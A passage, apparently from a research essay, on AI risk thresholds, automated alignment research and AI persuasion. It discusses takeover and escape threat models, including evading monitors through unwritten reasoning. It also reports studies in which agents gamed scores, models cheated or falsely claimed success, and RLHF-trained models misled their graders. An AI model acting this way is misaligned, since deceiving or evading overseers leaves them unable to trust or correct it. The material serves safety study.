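Greenblatt calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the details of the systems. Still, they imply that the band exists and is narrow. If 1% is the highest acceptable risk, and risk follows a straight line on logarithmic scales between the first two rows, an AI would reach the limit when it made AI development about five times as fast. With good countermeasures, it would reach the limit at a higher speedup.

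The table's measure of danger includes how likely the AI is to want to cause harm, so it differs somewhat from D(c). Only the last factor in the product, together with the opportunities people give the AI, corresponds to D(c).

Risk in this account also depends on more than the one dimension shown in the table. Greenblatt expects severe misalignment to become plausible (over 5% likely) well before the total risk becomes large, but is less confident of this if chains of thought stay readable. In that case, misalignment might become plausible only once AI is extremely capable, and the total risk would generally be lower. So two systems that speed up AI development equally could differ a lot in risk, depending on how much they can think without writing their reasoning down.

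### Necessary, sufficient or replaceable

How much each ability matters depends on whether a capable person is helping the AI. The table gives a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Ability | With a malicious, capable helper | AI acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | close to sufficient for a large cyberattack, not needed for other routes | probably needed to escape, unless someone lets the AI out |
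| Long autonomous work | partly replaceable by people and scaffolds | necessary |
| Strategic reasoning | replaceable | necessary for a lasting takeover, perhaps not for a sudden attack |
| Awareness of its situation | not needed | necessary for anything that has to stay secret |
| Unwritten reasoning | not needed | necessary only if monitors read and understand the written reasoning |

Hacking is the only ability that is nearly enough by itself to make an AI dangerous, and an attacker still needs an AI that can work for hours. The December results suggest that the best models have enough hacking skill and endurance to attack many ordinary networks. Gaps in the models' abilities therefore no longer offer much protection against misuse for hacking. Safety depends on who can use the models without safeguards, whether companies keep the weights secure, and how quickly defenders repair their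 software. These are Carlsmith's countermeasures, and a single theft can undo them overnight.

Gaps in ability may still matter for an AI acting alone. It would have to stay hidden, respond to opponents and keep its plans out of its written reasoning, all in the same attempt. Under the weakest-link rule, a serious weakness in any one of these would be enough to stop a secret takeover, but not an attack so fast that secrecy didn't matter. Persuasion could replace some of these abilities, since an AI that can talk someone into helping it gains that person's access and ability to plan.

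Of these abilities, developers could most easily do without unwritten reasoning. Alignment research needs coding, autonomy and probably some strategic judgement, so limiting those would make the AI less useful. It doesn't need unreadable reasoning, and research is easier to check when the reasoning is written out. A developer who kept to designs that reason in words could let the other abilities grow further before reaching the danger edge, but would be at a disadvantage if a neuralese design turned out to be faster or cheaper.

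## Studies of AI doing alignment research: which abilities make it useful

AI is much better at some kinds of alignment research than at others. Carlsmith divides this research into three kinds, by how people can tell whether the work is good. The table adds an example of each kind and the abilities it seems to need most.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example task | Abilities it needs most |
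|---|---|---|---|
| Work with a clear metric | a score | make a model agree less often with users who are wrong | coding, running many experiments |
| Ordinary empirical science | experiments, predictions and expert review | find out how a model represents a concept internally | coding, running experiments, choosing what to study, interpreting results |
| Conceptual research | thinking and arguing | decide whether the evidence that a new model isn't scheming is strong enough | philosophical judgement, calibration, honesty about uncertainty |

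(A well-calibrated researcher is right about 90% of the time when 90% sure.)

Carlsmith calls research conceptual if no experiment can test it before people have to rely on it. A question can therefore change category. Deceptive AI was once a subject for theorists, and researchers now run experiments on it. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging empirical science but a fairly weak one in philosophy, politics and predicting the future, where disagreements persist for decades.

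### Beating people on a score

Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of a problem people will face if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model labels some data, making mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the strong model ends up as good as if all the labels had been correct. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

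PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, and it actually scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on this problem at Anthropic. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

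The agents had an advantage in the comparison because they could invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts to the scoring system. But their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that they hadn't used to develop it, so they had done more than fit a method to one test.

Other methods carried over less well. One worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code. Wen and colleagues also took a method with a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. The method needed the model to have fairly clear preferences between replies before training, and its preferences on the production data were too weak. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking the model would help, but they hadn't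 tried one.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed their answer to one test question at a time and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. On the coding data, where the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs and so didn't need the weak model. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck had moved from having and testing ideas to designing scores that agents can improve without gaming or overfitting.

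A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten problems, including deception, excessive agreement with users, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents. Each team had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced one problem in a small open model without making it worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one chip.

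The agents' score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance a method closed. The score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, so one bad result lowered it a lot. For example, closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives a score of 43%, while the ordinary average would be 63%.

The best methods closed 26% of the gap for excessive agreement, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

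Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to the researchers. The study is good evidence that trial and error by AI is effective and cheap, but much weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas.

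Starting from a human idea made no difference to the agents' results when 30 runs with one were compared with 30 runs without. But in the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, giving each agent a different, loosely defined direction helped a lot, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. The agents in the later comparison had a newer model and a shared literature review, which may have replaced the human guidance.

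An agent that can test 150 ideas in two days needs little research judgement, but it would need much more if each test took a month.

In an early trial on a production-grade model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score using only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what is needed for plans in which each generation of AI helps align a stronger one. But the score covered only the ten known problems, and Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

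Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The qualifier "well-characterized" matters because agents can't optimize a score for a problem nobody has noticed. Some problems may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make trial and error far slower. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's general abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

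### Ordinary science: strong engineering, weak judgement

In most empirical research, researchers aren't given a score to improve. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task that partly resembles such research. The task used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The agents had to find the feature that best represented a given concept, such as the Portuguese language, among 131,072 candidates.

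An agent could write its own test sentences and see which features responded. For example, to find a feature for Portuguese, it might compare Portuguese sentences with English sentences about Portugal. It then submitted one feature without any information about that feature's score, so it had to decide when the evidence was good enough.

The table compares the best result among ten agents on each measure, averaged over 20 concepts, with features that experts had chosen.

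| Measure | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature responds strongly to the concept | 75.4 | 100 |
| Feature responds only to the concept | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Boosting the feature brings the concept into the model's writing | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that responded only to the right concept, but much worse at finding one that changed the model's behaviour. The set-up may explain part of this second gap. The agents' tool showed which texts activated a feature but not what happened when someone boosted it, and some of the experts' choices came from public presets for boosting features. Tan and colleagues found that agents could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but then often misread the measurements.

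A harder test is to give an agent a research question and nothing else. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables normally handles.

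A Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate credits for running experiments. The original authors then reviewed its two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, except for one software bug that people had to fix. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

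Their judgement was much worse. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked. Both finished with more than half of the AI budget unspent, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

The agents also had access to an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. If AI reviewers can recognize good research more reliably than AI agents can produce it, developers could use their reviews as a training reward. But this reviewer never saw a good paper by an agent, so it may reject everything.

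Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents were quick to drop attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. But one agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. It reported its data honestly but was far too confident about what it showed. A safety researcher needs both honesty and good calibration, and improving one may do little for the other.

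Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The weaknesses don't seem specific to one model, because a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all of them. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results show what limited AI research in mid-2026 and may already understate what the best systems can do.

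### Conceptual research: judging evidence without an answer key

In 2025, Carlsmith considered leading AI models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates and found them helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. This is one philosopher's impression, and the ability is hard to measure because experts disagree about which conceptual work is good.

The conceptual task that matters most to safety may be judging overall whether a new model is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't safely test this by giving a possibly misaligned AI a chance to do serious damage. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how relevant each result is to the new model's safety. They then have to combine the results, which is easy to get badly wrong if the tests share a flaw.

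Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. It passes three tests, each of which a scheming model would pass 20% of the time and an honest model would always pass. If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The chance that the model is scheming is then

(0.1 × 0.008) / (0.1 × 0.008 + 0.9) ≈ 0.09%

But if the tests all share one blind spot, a schemer that passes one will pass them all, and the chance is

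(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

The second figure is about 24 times the first, even though every individual test result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI does the research, because copies of one model share training data and ways of reasoning, and because there would be far more results to combine.

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as professionals, so they can be well calibrated on questions that have answers within months. But researchers may find out whether a safety assessment was right only when the model does something catastrophic, which is too late to learn from.

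Models are also less reliably honest on tasks that can't be done. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Research often leads to questions that the available evidence can't answer, and a useful assistant has to tell the user when that happens.

One way to test conceptual ability is to use unpublished research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have unpublished research that is probably similar to the hardest work people would want AI to do. An AI could try to reproduce or improve on this research without having seen the answers, as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

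AI may not need to be very good at conceptual research for a while. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI that matches top alignment experts, mostly by doing more of the current kind of empirical work. AI that was excellent at experiments could test many ways of checking arguments, including conceptual ones. A safety case would still need conceptual judgement to put the evidence together, but perhaps so little that people could supply most of it.

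### Ten research areas compared

In January 2026, the forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tried to predict whether AI will speed up safety research or capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) first. It scored five areas of each kind of research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI should speed up the area more easily. The table shows the average for each group.

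| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, fast feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Company incentives | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
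| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The post therefore predicts that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. But the two groups' scores overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), methods for controlling untrusted AI (5.78) and interpretability (5.53) scored higher than improvements to pretraining (5.37), which needs enormous computing power. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04.

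Feedback quality accounts for nearly all of the gap between the groups, which would shrink from 1.24 points to less than 0.1 without that factor. But feedback can improve. Weak-to-strong supervision belongs to scalable oversight, which scored only 3.9 for feedback, and three months later Wen and colleagues had turned part of it into a task with a clear score. The post recommends this strategy.

The numbers are one author's estimates, averaged with ratings from three AI models after about a week of work. The author stresses that the result is sensitive to the weights and that a general advance in AI could speed up every area at almost the same time. The model also leaves out the benefits of partial automation.

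A commenter disagreed about task length. They argued that once AI can do week-long tasks, measuring whether a new model is better at them could take weeks, which would slow capabilities research, while many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Higher safety scores for short tasks would narrow the gap but couldn't close it. Because that factor has a weight of only 1, the scores would have to be about 11 points higher on a 10-point scale.

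### A supervised assistant or a handoff

How useful AI already is depends on whether people want to supervise it as an assistant or hand the research off to it. People supervising an assistant can choose the question, interpret the results and reject bad work, but in a handoff they can't do these things, at least not in detail. Redwood Research suggests that a reasonable target for a handoff is AI that matches top human experts in safety research, judgement and managing the situation as a whole. The table compares this with what an assistant needs.

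| Ability | Supervised assistant | Handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | strong | strong |
| Choosing what to study | people can do it | as good as top experts |
| Conceptual research | people can do it | as good as top experts, even where nobody can check |
| Anticipating new safety problems | helpful | necessary |
| Strategic decisions under uncertainty | unnecessary | necessary |
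| Calibration and honesty | saves reviewers' time | necessary, since errors may go unnoticed |
| Staying aligned | during monitored tasks | through the equivalent of years or decades of work |

The last row follows from how fast AIs could work. Redwood Research imagines thousands of copies of an AI, or more, each working perhaps 50 times as fast as a person. In three months, each copy would do more than 12 years of work, and a small drift in its aims or beliefs could grow without any person noticing.

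The first AI systems wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were good enough, part of their job would be to make their successors wiser and better aligned. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this can work but doesn't know how good the first systems need to be. It also thinks that disagreements among today's safety researchers don't rule this out, because AI with the judgement of any one of several thoughtful experts who disagree with each other would probably be good enough. Poor choices could still make the work several times slower.

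People could also hand over only part of alignment research to AI. If AI were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems were ready. The AI would then need a less dangerous set of abilities, because skill at strategy would also help it take over. This partial handoff works as long as people can make decisions fast enough to keep up with the AI.

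AI therefore reaches the usefulness edge much earlier as an assistant than as a researcher that can be handed the work. Agents have already passed the edge for an assistant on work with a clear metric, where they beat what two researchers achieved in a week of tuning, at a cost of $18,000. In ordinary science, they can take over the engineering, but people still have to supply much of the judgement. None of the mid-2026 results suggests that AI was ready for a handoff.

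A full handoff also can't take place inside the band. Redwood Research defines full deference as a situation where people have given up control and would be in trouble if the AI were badly misaligned. The band gives people time to prepare for a handoff, with help from AI they can still stop.

Like the supporters of differential acceleration, Redwood Research wants to hand over to AI that is only slightly above the minimum ability required, but unusually good at conceptual research and judgement for its general level. It worries that this may be impossible if a handoff requires AI to learn from as few examples as a top expert does. An AI that learned so efficiently might quickly become superhuman if given far more data than any person sees in a lifetime. Redwood tentatively guesses that a handoff doesn't require such efficient learning.

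### Will commercial training supply what is missing?

Coding ability no longer seems to limit AI's usefulness for alignment research. In the 2026 studies, AI systems were weak at choosing experiments that could settle a question, abandoning a bad approach, interpreting measurements, and judging how much a result proves.

AI companies have good reasons to fix some of these weaknesses, which also slow down capabilities research. Carlsmith points out that biology, physics and product design also need AI that can do work that can't be measured by a simple score. Experimental judgement should therefore improve through commercial training, especially where it becomes clear within days that an idea has failed.

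The incentives are weaker for questions whose answers come late or never. Redwood Research expects companies to get AI to follow instructions well on short tasks that people can check, but sees little short-term commercial reward for good judgement where feedback is poor. For example, a company may keep its customers even if its model is overconfident about the motives of a future AI. Solving scheming also brings no short-term commercial reward, since a scheming model would try to look just as good as an honest one.

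If companies follow these incentives, AI will keep improving as a research assistant while the abilities needed only for a handoff lag behind. General capability would then have to rise further before a handoff became possible, and AI would also get better at hacking and at working autonomously for long periods. Deliberately training AI on conceptual research might make a handoff possible sooner, if developers can improve that ability selectively.

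## Experiments with people: explaining research and manipulating readers

While people still check AI's research, its usefulness is limited by how well they understand it. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in a test for deception and has to explain it to a busy colleague who hasn't seen the data. It will explain the flaw better if it can predict what the colleague already knows, which step they will doubt, and which example will settle the doubt. An AI that wanted to hide the flaw could use the same predictions to put the weak step in its argument where the colleague won't look.

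The ability to model a reader therefore makes an AI both more useful and harder to manage. It makes the AI's research easier to use, but it also helps with persuasion, which the AI could use to gain access or approval that it shouldn't have.

### Persuading and informing

We can distinguish explanation from manipulation by measuring how often readers accept true claims and how often they accept false ones. In a hypothetical example, two AI systems each explain 100 claims to a reader, and half of the claims are true.

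| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims the reader accepts | 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| False claims the reader accepts | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All claims the reader accepts | 75 | 50 |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 60% | 80% |

A is more persuasive than B but less informative. B's reader rejects ten true claims, though, while A's reader rejects only five. B is probably still the better choice for safety decisions, because trusting a dangerous model does far more harm than running another week of tests.

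More generally, if a share p of the claims is true, and the reader accepts true claims at rate t and false ones at rate f, then

share of accepted claims that are true = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

For a given p, the share of accepted claims that are true depends only on the ratio t/f, which is 1.5 for A and 4 for B. If an explainer made true and false claims sound equally good, the ratio would be 1, and a reader would learn nothing from being convinced. The ratio is especially important when true claims are rare, as they may be among proposed solutions to a hard alignment problem. If only 10% of the claims were true, 14% of the claims A's reader accepted would be true, compared with 31% for B's reader.

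Most persuasion experiments measure only how far people change their minds, so they can't distinguish A from B.

### How persuasive AI has become

One of the largest such experiments is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people about 8.3 points, compared with a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point.

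The models' facts were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, and rated 81% of them accurate. Whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

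The false claims probably didn't cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it said more false things but became no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of true ones. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by about five percentage points without changing their persuasiveness. So a developer who wants a clear explainer doesn't have to accept more falsehoods.

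Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI is more persuasive than people, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) traced much of the disagreement to differences in context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then made a much tougher comparison. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

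The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote about 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

People barely noticed when a persuader made false claims, as the share of claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A company would therefore find it hard to tell explainer A from explainer B by asking its researchers how much they had learned from an AI's report.

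The AI could also change what people did. In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21. But the AI's effect in the political conversations faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring for elections that are months away, but much less reassuring if an AI persuades a company to release a model next week.

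### How often people accept false claims

Two experiments measured acceptance of true and false claims separately, using questions with known answers.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people. Some took a ten-question quiz and earned money for right answers. The others earned money for persuading a quiz taker to choose an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the same persuasion task with other quiz takers, and a follow-up study used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.

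The last of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used either GPT-5 or another participant as the adviser. On the final question, the adviser always argued against the answer the person had already given, and was right about half the time.

The last column of the table applies the formula above, with p set to one half.

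| Experiment | Persuader | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 66% |
| Liu and colleagues | paid people | 85% | 35% | 71% |
| Liu and colleagues, follow-up | DeepSeek v3 | 92% | 35% | 73% |
| Liu and colleagues, same question types | paid people | 90% | 28% | 76% |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 55% |
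| Jones and colleagues | people | 65% | 33% | 66% |

In each pair, the AI resembles explainer A. It got true answers accepted more often than people did, but its advantage was larger for false ones. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the table suggests. In the GPT-5 experiment, the difference between the two advantages could easily be due to chance, and the DeepSeek comparison uses people from a different study. The rates also aren't comparable between the two research teams, because many of the quiz takers would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway.

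Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. They got 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Because Claude lowered scores slightly more when it was wrong than it raised them when it was right, it would have to be right more than 55% of the time to leave quiz takers better off than working alone. A good research assistant is right much more often than that on most questions. The risk is greatest on questions where the assistant is systematically wrong, because nothing warns the reader which questions those are.

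#### Learning whom to trust

People could protect themselves by learning which advisers are reliable. The earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues tested this with an AI that was either right in all of its first four conversations with a person or wrong in all four, and then argued about a fifth question.

One of these experiments involved 420 students. Some received one-line hints from the AI instead of having a conversation with it. For each student, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence; average confidence was 95%. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded students in conversation.

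| | AI was right four times | AI was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students became much more wary of an AI that had misled them, but an AI with a perfect record could then talk two-thirds of them out of a correct belief they were sure of. A scheming AI could exploit this by working honestly for months and then lying once about something important.

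Students who caught a mistake also had trouble explaining it. In an experiment with feedback, they thought it about as likely that the unreliable AI had made errors (an average rating of 5.7 out of 7) as that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). A safety team with the same difficulty might mistake sabotage for an ordinary bug and fix only the bug.

True corrections did persuade people more than false ones when they knew something about the subject. Across all four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their first answer were only about one percentage point more likely to accept a true correction than a false one, compared with about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. This advantage appeared only when people could talk with the adviser. One-line hints were equally persuasive whether true or false. Asking questions seems to help people spot weak arguments,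 but only if they know enough to recognize a bad answer.

The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study did learn to go along with Claude less often, even without an answer key. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and failed to shake someone's confidence in the right one, that person went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The quiz takers were paid for right answers and the students were not, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

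### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

A model can learn to mislead people without being told to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, where rewards come from people's ratings or from a second model that predicts them, can teach it to fool its graders.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, demonstrated this with two small models. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, both groups approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more correct. The approval rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% in one of the reading experiments, and the rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points. The readers were wrong in 58.5% of their judgements, compared with the 50% expected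 from random guessing.

The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. They also wrote less readable programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to try but failed a full set. A method that almost perfectly detects planted misbehaviour did no better than chance at detecting these errors.

The models are long out of date, but the incentive remains wherever people's approval is the reward. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that the same kind of training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language. One was paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression, which a fact-checker can't catch by examining each claim separately.

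Jones and colleagues found that two OpenAI models instructed to argue for assigned answers did so in different styles. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. But when arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Flattery is easy to notice, so a decline in it doesn't show that a model has become less manipulative.

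### Training for explanations people can check

Developers can instead reward explanations that a weaker reader can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) did this with school mathematics. The method repeats three steps.

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In a second, "sneaky" role, it practises writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
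3. The verifier trains again on both kinds of solution, so that the same tricks stop working.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The same training process had therefore made the model better at both explaining and deceiving, and the developer chose which it did with an instruction. This is the most direct evidence that explaining and misleading use the same skill.

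A model trained only to get answers right solved more problems than one also trained to write clearly, but its solutions were harder to follow. The method also requires problems with known answers, which much of alignment research doesn't have.

#### Adding an opponent

Debate is another way to help a weaker judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, which should lower the judge's acceptance of false claims more than of true ones.

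In experiments with people, debate has improved accuracy more than a single AI adviser has. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser that argued for the right answer in half the cases left accuracy about the same.

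The improvement is real, but the result is still poor, since guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. By design, about half the people began with a false belief about the topic, so debate had many mistakes to correct. Combining several people's votes, with some counting more than others, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. This is a problem for plans that use AI judges throughout because people are too slow to judge millions of training examples.

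Debate during training can stop a model from learning to fool an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics, using as the judge a weaker Gemini model that never saw the correct answers. Without debate, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up.

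Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between no debate and program-checked answers. Avoiding the decline after the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate worked only when the critic's messages had a length limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think this would normally happen unless developers restrict the players. The AI judge had much the same weakness as the people in the political experiments, who gave in to sheer volume. A 150-word limit fixed the problem, but it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

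*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit for weaker judges. It cites an earlier study of four oversight games in which debate worked best, though every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger. Debate may therefore move the danger edge further away without removing it.

Debate also depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue best for positions they already hold, which favours the truth as long as the models believe it. If two copies of a model share a mistaken belief about what a safety test proves, the copy defending that belief has the advantage. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about errors shared between copies therefore applies to debaters as well as researchers.

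### Company rules on manipulation

Two leading developers moved in opposite directions on this risk in 2025. In April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. It said it would instead handle persuasion through measures such as rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

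Under these versions, strong evidence of manipulative ability could by itself trigger extra safeguards at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI. OpenAI's approach makes some sense if persuasion is hard to separate from ordinary usefulness, since a threshold might then restrict any model that explains things well. But usage rules do little about an AI that misleads the company's own staff, and Google DeepMind's threshold also mainly addresses people misusing a model. Neither policy sets a limit on how often a developer's own reviewers may accept false claims in AI research, which is the rate that matters most for supervised alignment work.

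### From quiz takers to expert readers

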